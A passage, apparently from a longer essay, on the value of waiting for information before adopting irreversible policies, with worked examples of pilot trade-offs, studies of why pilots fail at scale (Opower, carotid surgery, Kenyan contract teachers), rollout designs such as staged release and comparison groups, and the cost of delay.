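E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the value before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose now. The difference is never negative, but it leaves out what people lose by waiting.

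Suppose a policy is worth 100 over ten years if it is sound and −200 if it is flawed, with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw. Once the whole country has adopted it, nobody can undo it. Adopting it now is worth:

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 200) = 70

If officials could learn at no cost whether the policy was flawed, they would adopt it only if it was sound, which is worth 90 on average. The information is therefore worth 20. Now suppose they have to run a one-year pilot to get it. The pilot costs 10 of benefit if the policy is sound, finds any flaw with probability q, and is small enough to do little harm itself. Running it first is worth:

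(0.9 × 90) − (0.1 × (1 − q) × 200) = 61 + 20q

The pilot beats immediate adoption only if q, the chance that it finds the flaw, is above 0.45. Officials gain 11 if the pilot is certain to find the flaw, and lose 9 if the flaw cannot show within the year, because q is then zero. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes such a loss as a premium that people pay to keep things as they are while they learn more. Officials get nothing for that premium if they learn nothing from the pilot.

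Longer pilots find more flaws but cost more. Each year of delay costs another 10, so a two-year pilot is worth running only if q, its chance of finding the flaw, is above 0.9. A three-year pilot is not worth running even if it is certain to find the flaw, so neither is waiting for a flaw that appears in year five. Waiting would be worthwhile if the flaw would cost 1,000 instead of 200, because adopting now would then be worth −10, while a five-year pilot that was certain to find the flaw would be worth 45.

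The case for a pilot also depends on lock-in. Suppose officials could adopt the policy everywhere and, if the flaw showed within a year, withdraw it at a total loss of 20. Adopting now would then be worth 70 + 18q, which is always more than the pilot would be worth. If lock-in raised that loss to 150, the pilot would be better whenever q was above 0.6.

Collingridge might have objected that nobody knows the 10 per cent or the q for a genuinely new technology. Croy answers that people need some forecast anyway, because flexibility is expensive and the mistakes it protects against may be rare or trivial. Without an estimate of how bad those mistakes could be, people can't decide how much flexibility is worth having.

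Waiting also has no value unless people learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish what people can learn without starting a project from what they can learn only by starting it. Biologists can study a forest's plants while the trees are still standing, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out what lies under the seabed. Similarly, a company can keep testing software for hidden defects, or wait for better AI reviewers, without using the software. But to learn how companies respond to a new tax, a government has to tax some of them, which is an argument for a pilot rather than simply waiting. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment provides the information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as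 an example.

Few estimates exist of how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

### Why successful pilots fail at scale

A pilot can be too small to change the conditions its results depend on. Suppose a city tries an AI-designed rent subsidy of £100 a month on 200 families. Landlords hardly notice, and each family is £100 better off. When the city extends the subsidy to 50,000 families, rents rise by £60 a month. Each subsidised family then gains only £40, and neighbours without the subsidy pay £60 more.

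The places that try something first are often the places where it works best. The American company Opower sends households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used data from Opower's first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the savings in the next 101. The prediction was too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error when press reports put the usual saving at about 2 per cent. Early trials had more customers who cared about the environment, and electricity companies had started with the heaviest users, who had more to cut. Each trial was randomised, so the error came from where the trials took place.

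Allcott gives a medical example with higher stakes. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation on the carotid artery in the neck was relatively effective, but the trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, although death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

A pilot in typical places can still miss a rare harm if it includes too few people. It may also provoke less opposition than the full programme, as happened in Kenya.

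Trials in several countries had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts improved learning at low cost. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested whether a government could achieve the same result. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. Each school in the first group received a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision, each school in the second received one on the same terms managed by the government, and schools in the third received none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had no detectable effect.

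The trial began in June 2010. In October, under political pressure and a year before the trial ended, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The prospect of so many new teachers led the national union to demand permanent jobs and union wages for them. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that teachers in the government's group were more likely than the charity's teachers to identify with the union and less likely to believe that keeping their jobs depended on performance. They were present in class 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for the charity's teachers.

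Bold and colleagues are more cautious about the union's role than about the difference in test scores. Slow payment of salaries may also have contributed to that difference. A charity that hired 64 teachers was unlikely to have worried a national union, so its success revealed little about how the union would react to the hiring of 18,000. The trial exposed the problem because it included the organisation that would run the full programme. Some versions of the contract worked under government management, but the government did not use them nationally. Failure at scale is not inevitable, since Bold and colleagues point to large deworming programmes that followed a successful trial.

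### Four ways to roll out an output

Officials can keep learning after a pilot ends if they plan for it before general adoption.

| Design | What it helps people see | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Harm that grows with the number of users | Later benefits for people in the last stages |
| Comparison group on the old system | What would have happened otherwise, and diffuse harm if the group is large | Benefits the group misses, and upkeep of the old system |
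| Expiry date | Whether the output still suits changed surroundings | Uncertainty for people who plan ahead |
| Planned follow-up study | Harm with a long latency | Money, and good records from the start |

A staged rollout limits the number of users while people look for flaws. The medicines program with 50 million users would cause 20,000 hospital admissions if its flaw took four years to find. If the company released it to 1 per cent of those users in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and everyone after that, it would cause 10,550 over the same four years. But this assumes the flaw takes the same time to find with fewer users. If doctors noticed it only after 20,000 admissions, the stages would delay the harm by almost two years without preventing any of it. The trading rule from the earlier example would look safe at every stage until half the market followed it.

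Keeping a comparison group may reduce a policy's expected value only slightly. Suppose the government adopts the ten-year policy at once but leaves 1 per cent of the population under the old rules. If the policy is flawed, the harm is spread evenly over ten years, and the comparison has a probability q of revealing it after five years. Officials would not notice the harm without the comparison, and this time they can still withdraw the policy. The plan is then worth 69.3 + 9.9q, which is more than the 70 from adopting without a comparison if q is above about 0.07. With 10 per cent of the population in the group, q would have to be above 0.78. A small group is therefore better, as long as it is big enough to reveal the harm.

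*The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2012) used a comparison group to study how long energy savings lasted in an Opower programme that had run since 2008. A comparison group also keeps some people practised in the old system, which makes it easier to return to. But it is little help in measuring effects that reach both groups, such as higher rents, and it is impossible when a change must apply to everyone, as a new constitution does.

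An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. The rule's supporters must therefore argue for keeping it, and vested interests can no longer preserve it simply by blocking change. An expiry date does not by itself reveal any harm the rule causes, and it can distort the evidence. If a tax relief for machinery is due to expire after five years, companies may rush their purchases into the fifth, which will make the relief look most successful just before the vote.

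Follow-up studies barely delay adoption, so by the time they find a harm, lock-in may have made it difficult to undo. They also need a comparison group from the start, like the one Tennessee's preschool lottery created. A legislature could set a law to expire a year after such a study is due. Otherwise, it may have to vote on renewal with only the early figures.

### The harm done by delay

In the worked example, nine policies in ten are sound, and a pilot delays all of them. Suppose an AI system designs a procedure for sorting emergency patients that would prevent 3,000 deaths a year. If a health service tries it in 1 per cent of hospitals for a year, 2,970 people will die who could have lived. Nobody will be able to identify them, so this harm is as hard to see as a flaw that appears late. Officials may give it too little weight, because people are more likely to blame them for a patient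 the new procedure kills than for one it would have saved.

Circumstances can also change for the worse during a delay. The OECD chapter points out that while governments wait for better climate science, warming and its damage may increase. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* notes that the opportunity to act may pass. A ministry that has the votes for a tax reform this year may not have them after a pilot. If a company updates its software every month, a year-long pilot will mostly have tested versions that nobody uses any more.

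Arrow and Fisher thought that irreversibility counts against a project, but that its benefits may still be large enough to justify going ahead at once. Croy likewise proposes only that some of the options people develop should be easy to correct. The health service could introduce the new procedure in most hospitals immediately and keep the old one in a few. If the new procedure is as good as it looks, this would lead to some avoidable deaths, but far fewer than if the other hospitals waited a year to switch. Some staff would also still know the old procedure if the new one turned out to be worse.
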